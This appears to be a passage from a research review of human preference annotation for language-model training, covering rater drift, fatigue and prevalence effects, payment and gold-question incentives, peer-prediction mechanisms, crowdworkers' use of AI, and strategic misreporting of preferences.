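The exam studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about preference labels. They measure severity, which cancels out when an annotator compares two answers side by side. Average severity can also stay the same while a marker's preferences change. For example, if half the essays are long, adding a point to every long essay and taking a point off every short one doesn't change a marker's average severity, but it does reward length.

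Estimating a separate severity for each trait, such as grammar or organisation, does not solve this. A marker who becomes harsher on grammar in general takes the same amount off both essays in a comparison. To capture criterion drift, the model must include a term that allows a property of the answer, such as its length, to have an effect that changes over time. The term d_t · C(y) does this in the model of confidence introduced earlier. The drift in Uto's table and in the English writing test is severity drift, and we can't tell from either result whether markers came to value different qualities.

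### Practice, fatigue and recent examples within a session

Several processes can change an annotator's judgement within hours, and they predict different errors.

**Practice** should make labels more consistent. Davis (2014) notes in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment* earlier reports that essay raters become more internally consistent with experience. In the English writing test, raters also moved closer to the expert standard. Practice therefore reduces random error. It may also reduce systematic error if annotators learn the right standard, but they could instead become very consistent at applying a wrong one.

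Fatigue should make labels more random, which pulls preference rates towards 50%. This is mostly an accuracy problem. Fatigue could also cause criterion drift by pushing labels in one direction, if tired annotators rely on features they can judge quickly, such as length or formatting.

Evidence from medicine suggests that performance varies with the time of day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They may have become worse at reading images, or just readier to call an image suspicious. To tell which, we would need to know what share of cancers they caught at each time.

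Mou and colleagues also use a study of 117,402 reports that junior radiologists drafted and senior staff then corrected. Drafts became less like the final versions over the working day, improved for a while after the midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. This pattern fits fatigue, but similarity to the final version is only an indirect measure of accuracy. When they scaled the pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect when their system should consult the radiologist, so they exaggerated the drift to test the system.

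**Recent examples** can affect how annotators judge the next one. An average answer may seem better after five bad answers than after five good ones. These effects largely average out if annotators see answers in random order, but they become systematic if the queue has a pattern, for example if every answer from a new model follows a run of answers from an older one. Comparing two answers side by side reduces the problem somewhat, because both follow the same earlier examples.

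The effects can also outlast a batch. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, reports that people's decisions were still affected by how common disease had been in an earlier block of images and by whether they had received feedback on that block. Annotators may therefore carry their standard from one project into the next.

### What the CIFAR-10H records can and cannot establish

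The best record of individual annotators within a session comes from CIFAR-10H, where the task was much simpler. In it, 2,571 crowdworkers sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, truck and ship. Each worker labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in, and the data include the order of the answers. Since every image has a correct category, researchers can follow a worker's accuracy from the first image to the last.

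Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with that on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%). Nine of them had passed the attention checks, which require 75% correct. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause the declines.

Chance is unlikely to explain all 18 cases. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and for a worker who is correct 95% of the time throughout, the difference in accuracy between the two halves has a standard error of about three points. Such a worker's accuracy would fall by more than ten points less than once in a thousand sessions. But chance would produce such falls more often among less accurate workers, so a count of workers who improved by more than ten points would be a useful comparison.

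The 18 cases are a rough count of steep declines, and do not measure how common drift is. A worker who fell from 97% to 92% would not appear among them, nor would one whose lapse straddled the midpoint and lowered both halves equally. Mou and colleagues then chose three of the 18 because their accuracy changed in distinct ways:

- One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. This worker passed only six of the ten attention checks.
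- Another fell to about 15% accuracy between images 100 and 120, then recovered. This worker passed nine checks.
- The third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. This worker passed eight checks.

They used these workers to simulate experts whose reliability changes, which is a reasonable way to test a system designed to handle such changes. The three curves are not typical of the 2,571 workers. The second worker's lapse is still informative because the attention checks, on which that worker scored nine out of ten, did not reveal it.

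These results concern accuracy and show neither severity drift nor criterion drift. A worker who starts labelling cats as trucks has probably stopped paying attention rather than changed their idea of a cat. Preference labels have no answer key, so the same records would not show whether an annotator was making mistakes or had changed preferences.

Subjective labels can change between sessions even when they are steady within each one. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators marked examples as annoying or not, in two batches labelled on different days. One annotator found 5.6% of the recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue is a poor explanation for the increase. The annotator may have become less tolerant between sessions,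 which would be severity drift, but we can't estimate how often this happens from one annotator's change on one judgement.

### Do standards rise as outputs improve?

As a model improves, its worst answers become rare, and annotators may start to object to answers they would once have accepted. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of change in several experiments. In one, people saw a series of dots ranging from blue to purple and decided whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue.

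The same thing happened with less visual judgements. People began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

This is a mechanism for severity drift. Psychologists often describe it as a change of "criterion", but they mean the threshold at which a person says yes, not the features a person values. The standard formula for this threshold is

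c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit is a correct yes and a false alarm is an incorrect one. A separate measure, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), describes how well the person tells the two categories apart. If d′ is 1, a person with a threshold of 0 catches 69% of true cases and wrongly flags 31% of the others. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts these rates to 34% and 8%, although the person can still see the difference just as well.

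Rare cases can also push the threshold the other way. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss targets that seldom appear. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) argue that the direction depends largely on feedback. When people learn after each decision whether they were right, they discover that targets are rare and say yes less often. Telling them that targets are rare has a similar effect. The widening that Levari and colleagues found appears mainly when the category has no clear boundary and people have neither feedback nor prior knowledge of how common targets are.

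Lyu and colleagues tested this with images of blood cells, some of them blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. In each block, blast cells appeared in half of the first 120 images and 20% of the next 240. With feedback, novices became less willing to identify a blast cell after the share fell. Without feedback, novices who had already completed the feedback block kept almost the same threshold (0.89 before the change and 0.91 after). They had carried over a cautious standard from the feedback block and kept it even while half the images showed blast cells. Medical professionals showed the same general pattern, with smaller effects.

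Other results support a real but variable effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common, although this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people widened their idea of mental illness as clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. There is firmer support for the opposite effect, in which people become less willing to report something as it becomes rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 outcomes, found that the threshold moved further when prevalence changed more, and that feedback amplified the shift.

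None of these experiments used answers from an improving AI model, so whether their results apply here depends on how similar the conditions are. Annotators who flag harmful or poor answers often use categories without clear boundaries. If they also receive no feedback and don't know how common bad answers are, they could plausibly widen those categories as bad answers become rarer. Suppose the true share of bad answers falls from 20% to 5%, and annotators still flag all of them but also start flagging 10% of the acceptable ones. They would then flag 14.5% of answers, so the measured improvement would be 5.5 percentage points instead of 15.

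Feedback could create the opposite problem. If annotators see the correct answer after each check and learn that bad answers are rare, they may miss more of them. If they missed 40% of the remaining bad answers in this example, they would flag only 3% of all answers, and the model would look safer than it is.

Both errors should be weaker in pairwise comparisons, because a higher threshold for "good" applies to both answers. But even without drift, preferences may seem to change as answers improve. For example, annotators might always give an accurate answer 3 extra points and a well-formatted one 0.5. When every pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and formatting is unrelated to accuracy, the better-formatted answer wins about 52% of the time. Once both answers are always accurate, it wins 62% of the time. A developer could mistakenly conclude that annotators had started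 to care more about formatting, when the only change is that the answers no longer differ in accuracy.

### Discovering criteria by grading

People's criteria are more likely to drift when they work out what they want by reading outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of practitioners who graded outputs to build automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them define the criteria, some of which seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen.

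Later criteria may well be better, since they take account of failures that nobody had anticipated. But the evaluator judged earlier outputs by a different standard. An evaluator who first notices invented citations in the fiftieth answer may have rewarded them in the first 49. The order in which people read the outputs could also affect which criteria they adopt.

This finding is directly about criteria, unlike most of the research on exams and rare targets. But the practitioners could decide for themselves what counted as good, while a hired annotator usually has to follow someone else's instructions. Those instructions may still leave part of the standard up to the annotator, as they did in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project.

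### Changes over weeks and changes of workforce

Over weeks, average labels can shift both because annotators learn and because different people do the work. In the English writing test, new markers were half a mark harsher than experienced ones at the first check on the shorter task. If new markers replaced 40% of an experienced workforce, average marks would fall by 0.2 even if no marker changed their standard. Experienced markers changed by a similar amount, a quarter-mark, over five checks.

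Turnover can also hide drift. If every annotator starts out harsh and becomes more lenient, but new recruits replace those who leave at a steady rate, the average severity of the workforce stays constant. A developer who tracked only the average would miss the drift, which is one reason to be careful with the steady control comparisons in the summarisation project.

The main danger for preference labels is that new recruits may value different things. Preferences vary by country, for example, so moving a project to another region could change how often annotators prefer lists to paragraphs. Showing responses side by side would not remove this criterion drift in the workforce.

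New instructions can change annotators' criteria abruptly, usually on purpose. If a developer decides that answers have become too long and tells annotators to reward brevity, the old and new labels reflect different criteria. The date of this change is known. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in labels around new instructions, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policy. But these events often coincide. A developer who introduces a new model and new instructions in the same week cannot tell from timing alone which one changed the labels.

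There is little evidence on how preference labels change over months. The comparisons described earlier, which ten people repeated after three days, covered too short a period to show this, and the rate of agreement does not show the direction of any change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe direct evidence from preference ranking as limited, and note that public datasets rarely record an annotator's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

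### Could distressing work change what annotators prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". This would be a form of criterion drift, but they have no preference-label data showing that it occurs.

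Public reports describe content moderators who see violent and abusive material all day, with high quotas, insecure contracts and little support. Research on emotion suggests that people use their own feelings as information when they judge quality. According to attachment theory, distress also makes people seek closeness and safety. A distressed annotator might therefore judge a warm, validating answer to be better than one that moves quickly to advice.

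Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. If vendors move workers between moderation and comparison tasks, workers might carry strain from one to the other, and their choices should then depend on what they worked on earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public sources do not establish how often the same people do both kinds of work. Or the comparisons themselves might involve suicide, abuse or violence, in which case preferences should change within a session as such prompts accumulate.

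They make five predictions.

| Subject | Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The longer annotators' total exposure, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Developers' records of individual annotators |
| Topic | The style is strongest in answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in neutral ones | Model outputs |
| Differences between models | Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Outputs and knowledge of working conditions |
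| Validation and advice | Affected models validate distressed users much more than they redirect them | Outputs and knowledge of working conditions |
| Borderline safety requests | Affected models offer emotional support more often than a formulaic refusal | Outputs and knowledge of working conditions |

Only the prediction about exposure would be tested directly on annotators. Annotators with more exposure have usually had more practice too, so a good test would compare people with similar experience but different exposure. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because distressing work might blunt an annotator's response to emotion and so weaken the preference for validation.

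The predictions about model outputs are less decisive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their hypothesis with a general push towards warmth, which they assume would affect all topics about equally. But calm, well-rested annotators might also favour warm answers to grieving users and plain answers to tax questions. The predicted differences between topics could therefore come from ordinary good judgement, or from a company's decision to make its model more supportive.

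Their planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, from three successive training stages and measure the style of the answers. In the stage that used preference data, GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons. The pilot can test whether the proposed measures are reliable, and perhaps whether an AI judge passes on this style. They make clear that it will not settle whether strain changes human preferences. Researchers would need annotators' individual records or a controlled experiment for that, and the experiment would require ethical review because it could distress the participants.

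## How do pay and quality checks affect what annotators report?

Pay and quality checks reward what a developer can measure, and annotators who respond to them will look for the easiest way of labelling that still gets them paid. Random labels only weaken the training signal, but if annotators follow a rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, they all err in the same direction, and the reward model learns the rule.

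### The cheapest way to earn a bonus

Suppose a developer pays a fixed sum for a batch of 50 comparisons. Ten of them are gold questions, which look like the rest, and the annotator earns a bonus B for getting at least eight of the ten right. An annotator who cares only about money and time will choose the strategy with the highest value of

B · P(pass) − cost of effort

The fixed payment is the same for every strategy, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the annotator gets each gold question right with probability q, independently, then

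P(pass) = 45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰

The annotator could guess, choose the longer answer without reading either, or read both carefully. Suppose these strategies take 2.5, 10 and 50 minutes per batch, and the annotator values their time at $12 an hour. The last three columns show the average net gain, excluding the fixed payment.

| Strategy | Cost | Gold questions right | Chance of passing | $3 bonus | $11 bonus | $16 bonus |
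|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $0.50 | 50% | 5.5% | −$0.34 | $0.10 | $0.38 |
| Choose the longer answer | $2.00 | 70% | 38% | −$0.85 | $2.21 | $4.12 |
| Read carefully | $10.00 | 90% | 93% | −$7.21 | $0.23 | $4.88 |

Careful reading pays better than guessing when the bonus exceeds $10.86, which is the extra cost of reading carefully ($9.50) divided by the extra chance of passing (0.875). But careful reading is the best strategy only above $14.62. Guessing is best below $4.57, and choosing the longer answer is best in between. A developer worried only about guessers might therefore raise the bonus from $3 to $11, which would replace random labels with labels biased toward longer answers.

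Labels biased toward longer answers can do more damage than random guesses, even though they are right more often. For example, if careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers 73% of the time, the score difference between the answers is 1. If 30% of annotators guess, the shorter answer wins 66% of comparisons, and the learned difference is 0.67. If 30% choose the longer answer instead, the shorter one wins only 51%, and the learned difference is 0.05. If 40% choose the longer answer, the reward model would rank it first.

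Choosing the longer answer is a profitable shortcut because it often matches the correct answers to the gold questions. If the developer picks gold questions in which the longer answer is wrong half the time, the shortcut passes no more often than guessing, and a bonus of $11 is enough to make care worthwhile. But a developer can balance the questions only for shortcuts it has thought of, and annotators could instead choose answers by their formatting or confident tone. Using 20 gold questions with a pass mark of 16 also lowers the necessary bonus, from $14.62 to $11.12, but ten more comparisons in each batch then produce no new labels.

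Gold questions can also change the labels of people who were already careful. An honest annotator whose taste matches the official answers 75% of the time would pass the check only 53% of the time, and could earn more by learning what the developer likes. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, the developer then loses the opinions it is paying to collect.

### What can a company observe, and what should it pay for?

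*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats annotation as a principal-agent problem, in which a company (the principal) sets a contract and an annotator (the agent) then chooses a level of effort that the company cannot see. In the model, the annotator considers a fraction η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company cannot work out η from the trained model's performance, because that depends on many annotators and other data. It also cannot work out from a single label whether the annotator was careful, because careful people may prefer different answers.

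The company can ask an expert to label some of the same pairs. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), and p and p_e are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose the first answer. If both would choose the better answer 70% of the time, c is 0.16. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who flips coins throughout agrees on 50%. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. A company that could afford so much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

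They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether the two labels match. The same formula applies, but c now measures how reliably a careful annotator repeats a choice. They expect c to be close to 1, but it would be only 0.36 if the people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days were all fully careful. A bonus for consistency would also reward always choosing the longer answer more than honest reading, because that shortcut produces perfectly consistent labels.

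The analysis compares the company's payoff under a contract with its payoff if it could observe effort directly. When the company pays a bonus for passing a test of n checks, the gap between the two payoffs shrinks slowly as checks are added. For large n, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), ignoring constant factors. At that rate, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the gap by a factor of about 2.3.

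Progress is slow because annotators adjust to the test. In the example above, an annotator with 90% accuracy passes 93% of the time. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, the same annotator would pass 99.9% of the time, but could let accuracy slip to 85% and still pass about 93% of the time. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 800, about 82% accuracy would be enough. A longer test measures effort more precisely, so annotators can work closer to the pass mark. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a broader class of tests. They point out that if annotators kept their effort fixed above the pass mark, the uncertainty about who earns the bonus would vanish exponentially fast.

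Paying annotators in proportion to the share of checks they pass does better in theory. The gap between this contract and the ideal shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so quadrupling the checks cuts the gap to a quarter. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the gap faster. The gap exists because people dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for it. If annotators cared only about their average earnings, a proportional contract would match the ideal with any number of checks.

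However, proportional pay can be expensive. In the worked example, careful reading gets two more gold questions right than the shortcut does and costs $8 more, so the developer must pay at least $4 per correct answer. A careful annotator would then earn $36 on average from the gold questions, compared with $13.60 from the smallest sufficient bonus. To recover the difference, the developer would have to cut the fixed payment by about $22, which a platform's minimum pay might rule out.

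Both papers also assume that an annotator who makes less effort produces noisier preference labels. Neither considers a rule that takes little effort to follow and is often right. Their theorems therefore describe how to pay for attention when the alternative is labelling at random, but a bonus that discourages random labelling may still make following such a rule more attractive.

### Gold questions in practice

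A good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the ordinary questions around it, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues. They find such questions by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, instead took its four test questions from items on which people had very high agreement.

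Either method could select questions that can be answered correctly with a shortcut. For example, if the reward model has learned to favour longer answers, the pairs it ranks most confidently may be those in which the better answer is also much longer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. The researchers told participants they would earn a bonus, worth half the base pay, only if they passed an attention check that looked like the other questions. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

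| Type of gold question | Accuracy elsewhere, passed both | Accuracy elsewhere, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from weaker ones more clearly, but the two gaps differ by only four points. With 45 people per group and seven other comparisons each, chance could easily produce that difference. The instructed questions were also an odd test of care, because one told annotators to select a response explaining how to humiliate a former partner. Anyone who kept to the main task and chose the safer response would have failed it.

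The experiment shows that gold questions can help a developer decide whose labels to trust. It does not show that bonuses make people more careful, because everyone could earn one and there was no comparison group without that offer.

### Why pay for agreement rewards guessing the majority view

When there is no official answer to check against, a developer might pay annotators for matching a colleague. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, traces this idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players earned points by giving an image the same label. The review describes such schemes as disguised guessing games. To score, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

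The same incentive affects preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a detailed answer and everyone knows it. An annotator who prefers the brief answer will match a randomly chosen honest colleague 40% of the time by reporting that preference, and 60% of the time by choosing the detailed answer instead. If half the annotators start choosing the detailed answer regardless of their own preference, it will win 80% of comparisons, and its learned advantage will rise from 0.41 to 1.39. Agreement between annotators will also rise, from 52% to 68%, so a developer who tracks agreement would think quality had improved.

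Annotators who are rewarded for agreeing with others may still answer honestly if they wrongly believe that most people share their opinion, a common error that psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A developer can also create an incentive to conform without paying for agreement directly. Keeping only recruits who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project did, rewards annotators for predicting the researchers' choices.

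### Can payment make honesty the best reply?

Peer prediction also compares each annotator with a colleague, but it accounts for how common each report is. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original 2005 mechanism, which uses an annotator's report to forecast a randomly chosen colleague's report. The annotator's pay is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the colleague's actual report.

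Suppose annotators read single answers and report each as "sound" or "flawed". Any one annotator finds a flaw in 20% of answers. When one annotator finds a flaw, a colleague finds one 40% of the time; when one finds no flaw, a colleague finds one only 15% of the time. An annotator who has found a flaw should therefore expect the colleague to say "sound", and simple pay for agreement would encourage the annotator to hide it. Under peer prediction, adding 2 to every score to keep payments positive, the payoffs are:

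| Annotator's report | Colleague says "sound" | Colleague says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| "Flawed" | 1.49 | 1.08 |

If the colleague is honest, an annotator who has found a flaw earns 0.6 × 1.49 + 0.4 × 1.08 = 1.33 on average by reporting it and 1.14 by hiding it. An annotator who has found no flaw earns 1.58 by reporting "sound" and 1.43 by inventing a flaw. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can earn more by changing strategy while the other stays honest. Honest annotators earn 1.53 on average.

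But they could all earn more by not reading. If everyone always says "sound", each annotator receives 1.84 every time, and anyone who switches to "flawed" gets only 1.49. This is also an equilibrium, and the labels contain no information. Everyone always saying "flawed" is another equilibrium, though it pays only 1.08. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the truthful equilibrium typically does not pay the most.

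Peer prediction also fails when an annotator's opinion provides no information about a colleague's. In that case, giving the same report every time does at least as well as reporting honestly (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). This could be a problem for questions of purely personal taste, where official answers are also hardest to justify.

### Repairs, and the shortcuts they miss

Kong and colleagues adjust the payments in the two-report case so that annotators earn more at the honest equilibrium than at any other. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism instead uses several items at once. It rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same item, then subtracts an amount based on how often their reports on different items match. Annotators who always say "sound" match just as often across different items, so they earn nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, under the usual assumptions,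 such mechanisms pay most at the truthful equilibrium.

Those assumptions leave out the shortcut from the gold-question example. Suppose honest annotators agree on 72% of shared comparisons. On unrelated comparisons, they pick the same side, left or right, 50% of the time because the answers appear in random order. They earn 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22 per comparison. Annotators who all choose the longer answer agree on every shared comparison and pick the same side on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The mechanism pays for agreement whether it is about quality or word count.

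Another proposal, the Bayesian truth serum, does not require the developer to know in advance how common each opinion is. Annotators give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Lehmann notes that the original version needs a large group and has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

Annotators' incentives also depend on how the developer converts scores into money. Most guarantees concern average scores, so they hold only if annotators value each additional point equally. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that pay often doesn't rise evenly with the score. If the developer in the example paid a bonus only for scores above 1.5, annotators could earn it only when both said "sound", so they would have no incentive to report flaws. The paper proposes an "enforced agreement" mechanism whose guarantee,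 when there are two possible reports, holds under any payment that rises with the score.

Annotators' impressions are also more detailed than the labels they report. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models annotators who have an impression on a continuous scale and choose a cut-off for turning it into a binary report. An annotator paid through peer prediction might move the cut-off for "flawed" to wherever it earns the most, which would look like severity drift.

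### How people respond to these incentives

In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, participants played a simple repeated game in which they reported private signals to one another for pay. According to Lehmann, participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) saw the possible earnings and quickly settled on dishonest reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay was more truthful.

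Collusion was easy in the game because people played many rounds, and answering honestly took no effort. Annotators who have to read two long answers may need a stronger incentive than those players did. But the result shows that people will sometimes answer honestly for a flat fee, and that a badly chosen incentive can make them less honest.

Other results in Lehmann's review are more favourable to incentives. In a trial with 1,284 Prolific participants, those rewarded for matching skilled forecasters' predictions made more accurate forecasts than those on flat pay, and were about as accurate as those rewarded for correct forecasts. They may have assumed that the skilled forecasters were usually right, so the best way to match them was to try to be accurate. The closest equivalent for annotators is a gold question with an expert's answer.

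Telling people that truthful answers will maximise their pay can also make their answers more honest, at least for a while. In one experiment, participants said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. Those who were told that truthful answers would maximise their pay said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when donations were real. However, the claim may be false if other people are dishonest, and participants could stop believing it. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these mechanisms yet, partly because few participants can understand them.

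Evidence from real labelling work is less direct. Platforms let a client reject work, which lowers the worker's approval rate and can lose them future jobs. The threat of rejection does not guarantee that workers are attentive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and AI models interpret the word "they", the researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Students they hired locally cost $68.75 per 100.

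Under the effort model, time limits could help or harm. If annotators must spend at least a minute on each comparison, the shortcut no longer saves time, and even a small bonus makes careful reading worthwhile. But they could do something else in another tab while they wait. A maximum of 15 seconds would do harm, because annotators could not read carefully in that time, whatever the bonus.

### When annotators ask an AI

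An AI model offers a better shortcut than answer length. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of the gold questions right and costs $2 per batch to use. An annotator who relies on it passes as often as a careful reader and saves $8. Since both strategies earn the bonus equally often, raising the bonus can't make careful reading the better choice. If many annotators consult the same model, their labels will also share its biases, and the developer will be paying human rates for an AI judge's labels.

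The best-known estimate of this behaviour, now mostly of historical interest, is from 2023, when researchers judged that 33–46% of MTurk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk of using AI in otherwise identical surveys.

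All of these participants had approval rates above 98%, so the threat of rejection had not kept AI users out of the MTurk sample. They received their pay even if the researchers suspected them of using AI. On Prolific, suspected AI use was 8% among people who were not asked to avoid it and zero among those who were, but with 50 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk led to worse data. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used AI, so these rates are estimates.

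Stanford GSB reports that about a third of roughly 800 Prolific users said they had used language models for at least some of their survey work. Some recent research looks for AI agents, which are programs that complete whole surveys by themselves. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

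Prolific has reported much lower figures. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that in a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms, no more than 1% appeared to be agents on any type of platform except MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in low numbers. Still, the studies show that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

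Researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers often notice AI use but have no reliable way to confirm it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had seen AI use. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. In response, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 30% had taken no action against workers. Rejecting work on such evidence will sometimes punish honest people who write fluently or work fast.

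None of these figures measures AI use in preference labelling, where it would probably be harder to detect because a preference label is a click, with no writing style to examine. Gold questions offer little protection. Xu and Malkin note that AI models can pass typical attention checks, arguably better than people can. A developer could record when annotators copy text and how long they take to answer, but an annotator might photograph the screen with a phone and wait before clicking.

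### Users who label for free

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they wanted from their question, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. But no one pays users to compare the answers carefully, and some will click either one to get back to what they were doing. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, add that the usual quality checks do not fit this setting, because the company does not choose the questions and cannot ask users to label the same pair repeatedly.

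They propose generating the two answers with different models, one of them known to be better. If attentive users choose the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

If a fully attentive user chooses the better model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), a half-attentive user chooses it 60% of the time, and someone who clicks at random 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and the company trains only on labels from the more attentive users. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the trained models.

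The method needs a long history for each user. It takes about 60 comparisons to distinguish a user who chooses the better model 70% of the time from one who chooses it 50% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The method also needs a good estimate of μ, since a user who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or mostly guessing with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ, and for most of their analysis they assume μ is the same for all users.

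Under that assumption, a user's taste affects how attentive they appear. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look inattentive, and the filter will remove their labels. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a user who always clicks on the longer one will look highly attentive. Filtering could then make the remaining labels more consistent but also more biased towards long answers.

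## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

Annotators can gain by misreporting if they care how the trained model will behave. Someone who wants shorter answers, or wants a model to favour one side of a political dispute, can often shift the model further in that direction by exaggerating than by labelling honestly. Without payments, a developer can usually remove this incentive only by ignoring how strongly people feel. The proofs do not show whether annotators act on the incentive.

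### Why exaggeration pays under a mean but not under a median

Suppose three annotators score how detailed a model's answers should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model towards the mean. Their honest scores are 2, 6 and 7, so the mean is 5. The annotator who wants 7 can raise the mean to 6 by reporting 10. The one who wants 6 can make the mean exactly 6 by reporting 9, and the one who wants 2 can lower it to 4.3 by reporting 0.

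If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6. The annotator who wants 7 cannot raise it, because any score above 6 leaves the median at 6 and any score below 6 lowers it. Similarly, the annotator who wants 2 cannot lower it, and the third already has the result they want.

A method is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), even annotators who coordinate their scores cannot all benefit under the median.

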